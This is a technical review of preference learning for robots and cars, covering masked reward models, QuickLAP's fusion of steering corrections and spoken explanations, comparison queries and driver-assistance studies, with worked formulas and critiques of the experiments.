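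The software decided when to stop by measuring the gap between the paths using the true features. A robot in a home wouldn't know those features, so the check would be harder there. The researchers suggest a person could judge instead. That would give people another chance to correct the robot, but they would have to watch it try the task several times.

### When the mask drops the wrong thing

The preference method depends on its list of objects. If the captioning software detects the drill but can't name it, GPT-4 can only attribute the detour to the shirt. The same fault can remove an object from the mask, and the policy then can't learn about that object, however many demonstrations it gets. Captioning errors caused most of the failures on the real robot.

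Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a softer kind of mask. A language model still marks which numbers describing the scene are relevant, but the software doesn't delete the others. During training, it adds random noise to each supposedly irrelevant number and penalises the reward model if its score changes:

training loss = mismatch with the demonstrations + λ × change in score caused by the noise

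λ controls the strength of the penalty. The reward model learns to ignore most irrelevant details, but it can still use a detail that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant if the demonstrations strongly support using that detail.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with an arm handing over a mug. With correct masks, both deleting and penalising beat a model that received the instruction only as an input. With masks from a language model, deleting did badly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while penalising still worked. The model without masks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match penalising.

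They also had GPT-5, a language model, clarify vague instructions such as "Stay away". They gave it the person's path and the shortest path between the same two points, to show which way the person had deviated. If the person's path swung away from the laptop, GPT-5 could complete the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". Its suggestions included the right reading 76.4 per cent of the time.

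A rule that asks the user when entropy is high would probably have caught few of the errors. GPT-5 gave an average of 1.12 interpretations per instruction, so it usually gave only one, and a single interpretation has an entropy of 0. The prompt encouraged this by asking for one or two commands. Designers of a robot that uses entropy to decide when to ask should have the model list several interpretations, and should check how often the ones it rates 80 per cent likely are right.

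### When behaviour misleads

The preference method assumes that a change in behaviour reflects a preference, but people also change their path because they are tired, in a hurry or answering the phone. The software's second condition, that the two abstractions match, rules out some other causes. If the can has moved, for example, the masks differ and the software ignores the pair. That works in a simulator that puts objects in one of three set positions. In a home, the can is rarely in exactly the same place twice, so a practical version would need a looser comparison, which would let through more changes that don't reflect a preference. Peng and colleagues didn't measure how often their rule counts such changes as preferences.

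The opposite error is also possible, because people don't always act on what they care about. Someone guiding a robot arm with a mug of coffee may watch the laptop and not notice how close the mug passes to a person. Their demonstrations would suggest that they don't mind the mug passing that close. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) address this in *Asking Smarter Questions* with a diagnostic method from their earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). The method uses variation in the demonstrations to find features the person taught poorly. A language model separately identifies features that are irrelevant to the task.

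The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to choose between two motions. In simulations without any hint about which feature to look at, starting from this corrected estimate recovered 13.0 per cent more reward than the standard approach after five questions and 11.3 per cent more after ten.

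In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting estimate and the explanation of what to look at each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload, but participants didn't significantly prefer having them. One liked knowing what the robot was unclear about, while another liked weighing up all the features without being told which to focus on. The researchers told participants which four things to care about and gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so the study didn't test whether the robot could discover an unstated preference.

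In Peng and colleagues' method, the absence of a detour is therefore weak evidence. The robot could reasonably ask about an object that many people avoid, even if this person has never gone around it.

### People who aren't typical

Unusual preferences or reasons are the hardest to infer. GPT-4's guesses reflect what people write online, and Peng and colleagues note that this text doesn't represent people worldwide. The 2024 follow-up has the same limitation, since it works only when the language model's guesses match what the person wants.

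Entropy doesn't solve this, because it detects when a model is unsure but not when it is confidently wrong. Suppose someone who uses a wheelchair steers a robot round a rug because its edge catches wheels. The model might assign a probability of 0.9 to keeping the rug clean and 0.05 to each of two other reasons. The entropy is only 0.57 bits, so the robot wouldn't ask. It would then avoid white carpets to keep them clean but roll over loose cables, which can also catch wheels.

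A simple remedy is for the robot to state a newly inferred preference the first time it acts on it, for example "I'm keeping off the rug so it stays clean". The person could correct that in a few words, which is less work than answering an open question, though the robot would interrupt them once for each new preference.

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) relies less on a model's general knowledge of what people typically want. It trains a vision-language-action model on demonstrations labelled with how the person wanted the task done. The model learns to follow those preferences and to recognise them in unlabelled demonstrations of a new task. The user then picks the behaviour they want by name. However, they can choose only from the preferences that the labelled tasks covered, so the method is little help to someone with an unusual preference.

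### What wanted help would require

To learn which help a person wants, the method would have to compare occasions on which the person divided the work differently. Suppose someone lets a feeding robot time the bites at breakfast but takes over at dinner, when there is soup and a guest. A language model could compare the two meals and suggest that the person:

- wants to time bites while talking (0.5)
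- is worried about hot soup (0.3)
- took over because the robot mistimed a bite (0.2)

The entropy is 1.49 bits, or 1.03 nats, so the robot would ask under either reading of the rule. It could offer the three explanations as choices, and the answer would change the assistance level α for bite timing in that situation, but not which objects the robot pays attention to. The robot would also have to log its own mistakes, or the model couldn't consider the third explanation.

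General knowledge may be an especially poor guide here. A model might well predict that people want help that saves effort, but most participants in Styler and colleagues' popcorn-making study preferred the slower joystick. It would be safer to treat the model's guess as a starting point that the person's behaviour can overrule.

The counting method for overrides allows this. Suppose the model gives an 80 per cent chance that this person wants to time bites in company. The robot could start as if it had already seen four meals in which the person wanted to choose and one in which they didn't. The estimate becomes

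(meals with an override + 4) / (meals + 5)

With the earlier penalties, the robot automates a choice only when this falls below 0.25. If the model's guess was wrong and the person never overrides the robot, reaching that point takes 12 meals, compared with 3 for a robot that started without a guess. A designer who trusts the model less could start with smaller numbers in the same proportion.

The method would also have to keep learning. Peng and colleagues' algorithm isn't designed to update its estimate after repeated use, but the people who tested Jenamani and colleagues' feeding arm at home changed their settings from one meal to the next. The software would need to store each preference with the situation it applies to and detect when the preference no longer fits.

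### What driving would require

Driving is further from what the experiments covered. The method compares two scenes at the start of a task, but the scene in front of a car changes constantly. Two drives down the same street also differ in traffic, lights and speed. The software would have to match short stretches of driving in which little had changed except, say, a cone by the road. It would also need a new threshold, because a path difference of 0.2 is meaningful only in the task the researchers chose it for.

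Drivers care how wide a gap the car leaves around an object, but a mask records only whether the object matters. Weighted features, as in the 2024 follow-up, suit this preference better. They also make it easier to stop a preference from reducing safety. If the language model inferred that a driver doesn't mind cyclists, a mask would remove cyclists from the policy's input. With weighted features, designers could let the preference increase clearance but never reduce it below the minimum.

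A car on the road has little time to ask questions. Ghose and colleagues' robot took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 170 to 190 metres in that time. The car would have to act cautiously at once and ask later, perhaps when it has stopped. By then the driver may not remember why they moved the wheel. Abi Nader and colleagues' *QuickLAP* instead uses what the driver says while making the correction.

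## Learn which objects to avoid from steering and speech

Drivers who nudge the wheel away from a traffic cone can also say why. *QuickLAP*, which Abi Nader and colleagues at MIT released in November 2025, learns from both the steering and the speech. After each correction, it adjusts the weights in the car's reward function so that the car should give the next cone more room without another nudge. It extends earlier work on robots that learn from pushes alone.

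### What one turn of the wheel changes

The simulated car in this work scores its path on up to six features: how close it is to the target speed, how well it keeps to the middle of its lane, whether it stays on the road, and how far it is from cones, other cars and puddles. Each score is 1 at best and falls towards 0 as the car does worse on that feature. For example, the lane score is 1 minus the square of the distance from the lane's centre, measured in lane widths, so a car a third of a lane off-centre scores about 0.89.

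Suppose a driver with a cone to the right and a puddle to the left steers slightly left. The cone score rises by 0.4, the puddle score falls by 0.3 and the lane score falls by 0.11. The driver may have wanted only more room around the cone, but steering cannot change only that distance, because moving the car changes its distance from everything nearby. Abi Nader and colleagues call this feature coupling. Pedals have the same problem, since a driver who brakes may also drift sideways.

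### Learning from a push alone

Most robot arms that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its original plan when the person lets go. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people usually push because the plan is wrong, so the plan should change. Their software works in four steps:

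1. It turns the push into the path the person seems to want, by bending the planned path smoothly around the point of the push and keeping both ends where they were.
2. It adds up each feature along the bent path and along the original path, and takes the difference.
3. It changes each feature's weight in proportion to that difference.
4. It plans the rest of the motion again with the new weights.

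The third step follows from two assumptions. One is that people are noisily rational, so a correction is more probable if it raises the score under their true weights. The other is that the true weights are probably close to the robot's current estimate. The software represents this with a bell curve around each estimate, and the curve's variance, s, sets how far the true weight might be from it. For one feature, let Δ be the change the correction made to its score and d the change to make in its weight. Leaving out terms that don't depend on d, the log of the probability of d is

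d × Δ − d² / (2s)

The d × Δ part favours weights that make the corrected path look better than the original, and the d² / (2s) part holds the weight near its old value. The sum is highest where its slope, Δ − d/s, is zero, which gives

d = s × Δ

The model also assumes that people dislike effort, but the effort term doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out. With s = 1, the turn of the wheel raises the cone weight by 0.4 and lowers the puddle weight by 0.3. If both weights started at zero, the car now gets a higher score for driving close to puddles.

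Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a robot arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup, held it too high above the table or took it over a laptop, and people pushed the arm to correct the motion. The learning arm needed significantly less force and less time in contact than an arm that sprang back to its plan. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the learning arm 5.10 for how well it understood them and the other arm 1.70. They didn't find the learning arm more predictable (4.70 against 4.90). One participant said that after a hard enough push it "would seem to fall into another mode".

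Learning weights from a push has an advantage over only following it, because the robot can apply the weights to objects it hasn't reached yet. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in simulation. A robot that only bent its path in the direction of each push needed more corrections to get around a laptop than one that learned from each push and replanned. Similarly, a car that learned from the driver's correction at one cone would need less correction at the next than a car that only followed the steering.

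But these tests mostly avoided the puddle problem. In the ten-person study, the arm learned only one weight per task, so a push could not teach it the wrong feature.

### Guessing which feature the person meant

Losey and colleagues also tried tasks with more than one unknown weight. To handle coupling, they assumed that a person means to change one feature at a time. The software finds the feature that the correction changed most and updates only its weight.

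The first test of this used a simulated person who tended to accidentally pull the arm towards their own body. This person had to correct the arm during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one.

The results with 12 real people were mixed. When the arm held the cup both too high and at the wrong angle, it learned better weights by updating one at a time. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the cup's angle from accidental changes, but the arm learned the height less accurately. The rule made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed. People felt they had less to undo, but the researchers had told them which method they were using, which may have influenced their answers.

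The rule happens to work for the cone and the puddle because the cone score changed most, so only the cone weight moves. If the puddle had been a little nearer, the changes might have been +0.3 for the cone and −0.4 for the puddle. The software would then have updated only the puddle weight, and the car would have learned to favor puddles and learned nothing about cones. The size of a change depends on where the objects are, so it is a poor guide to what the driver intended.

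### What the words contribute

*QuickLAP* replaces this guess with the driver's own words. A speech recogniser transcribes them, and the language model GPT-4o processes the text in two calls. Both prompts describe every feature and include how much the correction changed it.

The first call produces a mask that marks each feature the words concern with a 1 and the rest with a 0. The prompt includes a warning that a feature may be irrelevant even if it changed a lot. The second call produces a proposed shift in each feature's weight and a confidence in that shift from 0 to 1. For "Stay away from the cone", the mask would mark only the cone, and the second call would propose a large shift with high confidence. For "Stay away!", the mask might mark both the cone and the puddle, and the second call might propose smaller shifts with less confidence.

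Each output has its own place in the calculation. The mask sets the prior variance s. A feature with a 1 gets a variance of about 1, so its weight can move freely, and a feature with a 0 gets a variance close to 0, which holds its weight in place. The confidence sets a second variance, v, which measures how far the proposed shift might be from the shift the driver wants. With the scale setting in the experiments, and leaving out a tiny constant,

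v = (1.2 × (1 − confidence) / confidence)²

A confidence of 0.8 gives a v of 0.09, a confidence of 0.5 gives 1.44, and a confidence of 0.2 gives 23.

The proposed shift, μ (mu), then enters as a noisy measurement of d. This adds one term to the log probability:

d × Δ − d² / (2s) − (μ − d)² / (2v)

The slope is now Δ − d/s + (μ − d)/v. Setting it to zero and solving for d gives the update:

d = (v × Δ + μ) / (v/s + 1)

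The same formula is easier to read as a weighted average:

d = v/(v + s) × (s × Δ) + s/(v + s) × μ

Here s × Δ is the change that steering alone would have made, and μ is the change that the words suggest. The vaguer the words, the larger v is and the more steering counts relative to them. The car can calculate this almost instantly, without training on earlier drivers.

In the example, the driver says "stay away from the cone" during the turn. Suppose the cone has a proposed shift of 0.8, a language variance of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1.01. Its weight changes by (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.8) / (0.1/1.01 + 1) = 0.84 / 1.099, or about +0.76. Suppose the puddle has a proposed shift of 0, a language variance of 10 and a prior variance of 0.01. Its weight changes by (10 × −0.3) / (10/0.01 + 1) = −3 / 1001, or about −0.003.

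The table adds two cases. One uses the mask without the proposed shift. In the other, the driver says only "Stay away!", the mask marks both objects, the confidence is 0.5, and the proposed shifts are 0.4 for the cone and 0 for the puddle.

| Evidence the car uses | Change in cone weight | Change in puddle weight |
|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| Steering and the mask | +0.40 | −0.003 |
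| Steering and "Stay away!" | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| Steering and "Stay away from the cone" | +0.76 | −0.003 |

The mask removes the mistake about puddles, and the proposed shift makes the lesson about cones stronger. A vague phrase only reduces the mistake.

### Side effects of the formula

The language model is given the change that steering made to each feature before it proposes a shift, so its proposal already reflects the steering. The formula then counts the steering again as separate evidence. This hardly matters when the words are clear, because steering has a weight of only about 0.09 in the average for the cone. If the words are vague, the car's estimate may become more certain than it should.

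To keep the weights stable, the software also caps each proposed shift at five times the change in that feature's score. If a driver steers round a cone on a dry road and adds "and I hate puddles", the puddle weight stays the same, because the turn didn't change the puddle score and the cap is therefore zero. Abi Nader and colleagues designed the system for words that explain a correction and leave words without a correction to future work.

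The example gave unmentioned features a prior variance of 0.01, but the experiments used 0.000001, which in effect freezes their weights. This relies more heavily on the mask than Hwang and colleagues' softer version does. If a driver avoided puddles ten times while talking about cones, the puddle weight would stay where it was.

### Results with simulated drivers

Abi Nader and colleagues ran 600 simulated drives in four scenes. The simulated driver had a fixed set of true weights and stepped in at set points, up to four times in a drive, when the car came too close to a cone. Each time, the driver said one of six phrases, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The researchers then compared the proportions among the car's learned weights with the true proportions. Overall size doesn't matter here, because doubling every weight leaves the best path unchanged. Lower numbers are better:

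| Scene | Steering alone | Steering and the mask | *QuickLAP* | Reduction against steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, one cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

The paper's summary gives an error reduction of over 70 per cent, but only the two simplest scenes reach that figure. The average error across the four scenes fell by 59 per cent. The other cars probably explain the smaller gains. In the three- and four-lane scenes, the driver's true weight for keeping away from cars was 50, the largest of all, but the driver only stepped in near cones, so most of the phrases gave the system no reason to change the weight for cars.

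The paper reports the error for the cone and puddle as 0.076 ± 0.109 and calls the second number a standard error, but the standard error of non-negative numbers can't exceed their average. It is more likely a standard deviation, in which case the error depended heavily on the phrase. The averages across all four scenes show a clearer pattern. The error was 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.277 with "Be careful", which was still much lower than the 0.514 with steering alone.

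A version that dropped steering from the formula and used only the proposed shifts did almost as well as the full system. In the four-lane scene its error was 0.202, against 0.206. The name "language only" is a little misleading, since the language model still received the changes the steering had caused. When the researchers withheld that information too, the error rose sharply because the model could not determine what "Stay away!" referred to.

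Results were similar for a simulated robot arm that had to carry a block past an obstacle, where steering the arm away from the obstacle also moved it farther from its target. The error was 0.102 with physical corrections alone, 0.044 with the full system and 0.043 with language only. Twelve expert users then corrected the arm themselves, using a 3D mouse and a microphone. Both versions that used language again did better than physical corrections alone.

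### Fifteen people at a steering wheel

The main study had 15 non-expert participants, who sat at a gaming steering wheel with pedals and a microphone. Each person did three rounds, one with steering alone, one with language only and one with the full system. In each round, they watched the driving behaviour they were supposed to teach, corrected the car by steering and speaking, and then watched what it had learned.

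Language alone did worse with real people. The full system's error was significantly lower than that of language alone (p = 0.015) and steering alone (p = 0.040), and participants ranked it above both. They found it significantly more understandable and more collaborative than steering alone. Its average ratings for ease and predictability were also the highest, but those differences were not significant. Abi Nader and colleagues point out that participants gave feedback in the same way for every method, which may have hidden any difference in ease of use. Speaking while steering may also be extra work.

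Both the method and the scene changed each round. The researchers balanced the pairings, so no method got only the easy scenes. But each person still ranked methods they had used on different roads, which makes the rankings less precise in a group of 15.

The language-only version probably did worse because the simulated driver's phrases were all about the object to avoid, while participants said things like "move to the right lane", which gives a manoeuvre but not the reason for it. With phrases like these, the confidence is lower and the formula relies more on steering.

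Two mishaps show how the two signals can make up for each other's errors. One person said "stay away" while accidentally steering towards the obstacle. With the numbers from the example, if the turn had lowered the cone score by 0.4 and the proposed shift had still been 0.8, the cone weight would have risen by 0.69, whereas steering alone would have lowered it by 0.4. Another person's "cone" came out as "coin", but the scene had a cone and no coin, so the language model interpreted the word as "cone".

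### The drivers' own preferences

The 15 participants were teaching a behaviour that the researchers had chosen. The study therefore measured how well people could pass on a preference they had just seen acted out, not whether the car could learn what they themselves wanted. Bajcsy and colleagues and Losey and colleagues also chose the behaviour for their participants. They had a good reason, since researchers can't calculate an error without knowing the true weights, but the choice probably makes the task easier. Someone who has just watched a car swing wide of a cone knows which feature to talk about, while a driver who feels vaguely uneasy may not. Abi Nader and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that drivers mostly follow the same rules of the road, but those rules don't specify how much room to leave a cone or whether to avoid a puddle.

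A study of cruise control shows that researchers can test people's own preferences if they measure something other than the weights. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes work done largely at the carmaker Porsche on a system that controls a car's speed on a known route. Drivers can override the system with the pedals or change the set speed, and the software learns a new speed for that stretch of road from each override.

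Drivers react late and then overcorrect, so the system doesn't copy them exactly. It extends each pedal override back in time by half its length, up to three seconds, to cover the time before the driver reacted. It then averages the driver's speeds with its own plan and smooths the result. If the plan was 70 km/h and the driver pushed the car to 80, the next drive would be at 75. If the driver pushed to 80 again, the one after would be at 77.5.

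Forty-three people who regularly use driver assistance drove a 4.5-kilometre simulated country road several times, first with the ordinary system and then with the learning one. Their average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and 34 of them rated the learning system higher. The share of driving time they spent overriding the system to make the car drive as they liked fell from 54.7 per cent to 23.0 per cent. Because everyone used the ordinary system first, practice may explain part of the gain.

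The car in the study learned from every correction, including some drivers' accidental pedal presses, and those drivers found the mistakes difficult and irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues recommend sorting corrections by their likely cause and learning only from those that a driver makes consistently in the same place. Spoken reasons would help with the sorting, since few people explain an accidental press. *QuickLAP* could also apply what it learns to any cone on any road, whereas the Porsche system stores speeds for particular places and doesn't learn why the driver wanted them.

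### Objects the car has no feature for

*QuickLAP* can change only the weights of features its designers included. When someone steers around a pothole, the lane score changes, and perhaps the puddle score, but the method has no pothole weight to adjust.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) examines this problem with a robot arm. For each push, the software estimated how well the robot's known features could explain it. The estimate was near zero when people were correcting something the robot had no feature for. Those pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so software that learned from every push learned things nobody had meant to teach.

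Speech could help when the driver is avoiding an object that isn't on the feature list. If the driver says "pothole" and the mask marks no features, the weights barely move, which is the safest outcome. But the language model may instead pick the nearest feature on its list, as it did in the coin example, where that was right because the speaker meant a cone. If it turned "pothole" into "puddle", the car would learn to avoid puddles for a driver who has no opinion about them. The researchers didn't test objects missing from the list.

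As a safeguard, the designers could add "none of these" to the list and save the driver's sentence whenever the language model chooses that option. If enough saved sentences mentioned potholes, the designers would know to build a pothole feature next. Abi Nader and colleagues suggest generating features automatically, with methods like the one Peng and colleagues use to guess what an instruction left out. Either way, the designers would need to decide which weights a driver's words may lower.

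### How far the car travels before the words count

Each spoken correction passes through four stages before the weights change. Abi Nader and colleagues report how long each took, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 13.9 metres every second:

| Stage | Time (seconds) | Distance at 50 km/h (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the words | About 1 | 14 |
| Turning speech into text | 1 to 2 | 14 to 28 |
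| First call, for the mask | 0.4 to 1.5 | 6 to 21 |
| Second call, for the shift and confidence | 0.4 to 1.5 | 6 to 21 |
| Total | 2.8 to 6.0 | 39 to 83 |

The car has usually passed the cone by the time it learns to avoid it, so the driver has to steer around that cone, and what they say helps with the next one. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels twice as far during the delay as it does at 50. Abi Nader and colleagues say they didn't optimise their code, and that smaller models and speech recognition inside the car could bring the delay below a second. The driver would still need about a second to say the sentence.

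The delay between steering and speech also affects when the car should update its weights. If it updates them from the steering at once and adds the driver's words later, it may drive the next 80 metres with weights that favour puddles. It would be safer to follow the steering immediately but wait for the words before updating the weights.

The moment the driver steps in is another clue, available before the driver says anything. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it moved objects. The method assumes that the robot's behaviour looked steadily worse to the person before the correction, and that the corrected path was better than the original at each point. Software trained on the behaviour before the correction could predict when a person would step in, with an average error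 of about 0.9 seconds. Software trained on the corrected path was better at inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Combining the two worked well for both tasks, even for people whose corrections the software had never seen.

Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the method to change how a robot behaves, and the arm's task was to reach a location, which is closer to a goal than to a preference about obstacles. But *QuickLAP* ignores timing, which could matter on the road. Someone who steers 60 metres before a cone probably wants more room than someone who makes the same turn at 10 metres, although the second driver may have turned late because they were looking at the mirror.

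### Asking for the reason afterwards

Tesla already asks drivers on a large scale to explain their interventions. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, a software update in late April 2026 made this compulsory for every intervention in the company's driver-assistance system. A prompt stays on the screen until the driver picks a reason or records a voice note.

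ArenaEV reports that the preset reasons for taking over (navigation, preference, discomfort and critical) don't always match the situation, so drivers often choose one at random. The prompt also appears just after the driver takes over, when a distraction is least welcome. Even an honest answer of "preference" wouldn't show whether the driver objected to the cone or the lane. A voice note could, and the driver can record one without choosing from a menu. *QuickLAP* needs this kind of explanation, and it could use a recording made during the turn and processed later.

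Some cases will stay unclear, and a parked car could show the driver the scene again and use the correction method from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026). The method replays a robot's motion unchanged while the person moves objects in a virtual copy of the scene until the motion is acceptable. Because the robot's path stays the same, only the object that moved can explain the edit.

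The researchers tested the software on a robot arm that had to avoid a laptop with a cup beside it. When corrections moved the robot, every version learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood, but when corrections moved the laptop, the best version learned to avoid the laptop. That version depended on relations between objects that the researchers had specified by hand. They also made all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study.

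On a car's screen, a driver could drag the cone farther from the replayed path and leave the puddle where it was. This would indicate, without speech, that the driver wants to avoid the cone and not the puddle. How far the driver moved the cone would suggest how much room they want.

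## Learn a driver's preferences from comparisons, driving records and instructions

A parked car could also show the driver two ways of passing the same cone and ask which one they would rather ride in. The driver doesn't have to steer well or explain what bothered them. Each answer gives little information, so the software has to choose its questions carefully. Other systems learn preferences from recordings of how people drive, or from short instructions such as "I'm late for work".

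### Learning from a choice between two drives

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, score each drive as a weighted sum of features and assume that people are noisily rational. The chance that a person picks drive A over drive B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The software keeps a large sample of possible weights and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after each answer.

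Suppose drive A gives a cone plenty of room but slows down, while drive B keeps its speed and passes close. A's cone score is 0.5 higher than B's, and its speed score is 0.4 lower. The software starts with three equally likely kinds of driver (the numbers are invented), and the driver picks A:

| Possible driver | Cone weight | Speed weight | A's score minus B's | Chance of picking A | Probability after the answer |
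|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 83% | 51% |
| Balanced | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 56% | 34% |
| Hurried | 1 | 4 | −1.1 | 25% | 15% |

The average cone weight rises from 2.5 to 3.0, and the average speed weight falls from 2.5 to 2.0. The hurried driver still has a probability of 15 per cent, so later answers can largely correct the effect of one careless answer.

### Choosing the next question

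Bıyık and Sadigh's software looks for the question whose less informative answer rules out the most. It scores each question as 1 minus the average chance of that answer. In the example, the average chance of picking A is 55 per cent, so the question scores 45 per cent. If A were better than B on both cone and speed, almost everyone would pick A, and the question would score about 10 per cent.

This rule would give two identical drives the maximum score, 50 per cent, because people would choose between them at random, but their answers would teach the software nothing. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis (Bıyık, 2022), discusses the rule's failures and also uses another rule, which scores a question by how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights, so identical drives score zero. When 18 people taught a robot arm to serve a drink, the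 software learned significantly faster with this second rule than with random questions.

The other difficulty is speed. In a driving simulator, computing each question took an average of 79.2 seconds, and the person had to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh cut the average to 5.5 seconds per question by preparing ten questions at a time. Their software samples 500,000 pairs of drives in advance, each a possible question, and keeps the 200 that score highest. It then repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the lower-scoring one until ten remain. The software can't use the answer to one question when choosing the others in the same batch, so it may need to ask more questions.

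### Asking for the reason

If drive A also stays nearer the middle of its lane, a person who picks it may care about the cone, the lane or both. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, therefore ask the person which feature was most responsible for the choice. Their model assumes that the chance of naming a feature rises exponentially with the feature's weight multiplied by how much the two drives differ on that feature. Answering "the cone" is then evidence for a high cone weight, and the person doesn't have to watch another pair of clips to provide it.

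The software counts the choice and the reason as independent evidence, which can make it overconfident. In the example with only two features, someone who picks the drive with more room has almost no reason to give except the cone. Counting that reason would still raise the probability that the driver is careful from 51 to 65 per cent. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative model that would avoid this mistake by allowing only reasons consistent with the choice.

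In simulations with seven driving features and up to 40 questions, asking for reasons gave significantly more accurate weights. In a pilot with a few real people, it also seemed to make their choices more consistent. Basu and colleagues estimated that a person comparing two drives whose scores differ by 0.5 would pick the better one 69 per cent of the time without being asked for a reason and 94 per cent of the time when asked. This difference may be partly because the software picked pairs that differed in only a few features. In the main laboratory study, people preferred the car that had learned from their reasons.

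### How far drivers differ

Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten people 150 questions each about a simple simulated road to learn how much weight each person gave to staying in lane, speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving in the test scene. Most people's weights were very similar, but one person preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable to keep up speed. Both would probably choose differently in a real car.

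Another study with ten people, described in Bıyık's thesis, found more variation. The participants' weights for avoiding collisions and for speed were similar, but their weights for keeping to the lane centre and away from the road edge varied widely. The software started everyone from the same estimate, which it had learned from 50 earlier questions and which was meant to represent legal driving. This shared starting point probably accounts for some of the agreement but can't explain the differences.

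The disagreement over lanes affects whether drivers want to avoid objects, because a car usually has to leave the lane centre to go round something. Suppose two drivers both give potholes a weight of 2, and going round one raises the pothole score by 0.4, for a weighted gain of 0.8. Moving over by a third of a lane lowers the lane score by 0.11. A driver with a lane weight of 2.5 loses 0.28 and would want to go round, while a driver with a lane weight of 10 loses 1.1 and would rather drive over the pothole. Software that learned from this choice alone might infer that the second driver doesn't mind potholes.

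These two studies included no objects except other cars, so it's unclear from them whether people agree about puddles, potholes, animals, debris or cyclists. Abi Nader and colleagues gave cones a weight of 40 and puddles 3 in their busier scenes, but they chose those numbers themselves. Drivers probably mostly agree about objects that could cause a serious crash and differ about those that only splash or shake the car. Researchers could test this with comparison questions that show the same swerve around a cyclist, a fallen branch, a puddle and a pothole. If this is right, a carmaker could use the same high weight for cyclists for every driver and ask each driver about puddles instead.

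### Learning a feature that designers left out

People can also look more alike than they are when the software has too few features to tell them apart. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tried to learn a missing feature from the same kind of answers. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, then a fixed test of 75.

The software first learned weights for four ordinary features. It then added a fifth, a single number that a small neural network computed from the car's position across the road, speed, heading and distance from another car. Training adjusted the network and the weights together until the total score predicted people's choices on 70 of the questions. The researchers used the other 30 to select the best networks.

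On the test, the fifth feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 people, by 2 to 21 per cent. The exception was the person whose choices the four features already predicted best. With four features, the best path was almost the same for everyone except one person, who had often chosen drives in reverse. With the fifth, the paths varied from person to person, and all were still safe except the path for the person whose predictions had not improved.

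The network can learn only from the information it receives. One driver's learned feature favoured a position to the left of the other car but couldn't distinguish ahead from behind, because the network received only the distance. Adding an input for whether the gap was growing showed that this driver preferred to be ahead. Similarly, the network couldn't learn a driver's dislike of potholes unless the car could detect potholes and the questions included some. Katz and colleagues generated their questions from the four original features, so people may have had few chances to reveal other preferences.

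They also had to keep the questions realistic. When they selected questions only for how informative the answers would be, people had to choose between crashing repeatedly into another car and leaving the road to drive backwards. They instead showed people drives that would each be the best choice for some possible set of weights.

### When several sets of weights explain the same answers

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare drives without asking passengers which they preferred. The car would measure the passenger's emotions and assume they preferred the drive with the higher average emotion score. The software learns weights for speed, smoothness and motion sickness, while the weight for collision risk stays fixed. The researchers tested it on three simulated passengers, each with low, medium and high susceptibility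 to motion sickness, making nine cases. Emotion scores improved in seven of them after 256 drives of up to a minute each, which could take a real passenger more than four hours.

The weights it learned are hard to interpret. A passenger called Bob had the same formula for his emotions at every level of susceptibility, but his learned weight for motion sickness was 0.81 at the lowest level and 0.03 at the highest. Hard acceleration makes people sick, so the software can explain the same choices by a dislike of hard acceleration or of motion sickness. Similarly, if cyclists on a driver's route mostly ride beside parked cars, the software may learn a dislike of parked cars when the driver is only avoiding the cyclists.

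A weighted sum also struggles with sharp limits. Another simulated passenger, Zoey, was happy at speed until her sickness passed a threshold, and then extremely unhappy. When she was highly susceptible to sickness, she passed the threshold in one of her four final test drives, and her average score fell from 0.746 to −33.25. A driver who doesn't care how close the car passes a puddle, as long as no wheel goes in, would be hard to learn from for the same reason.

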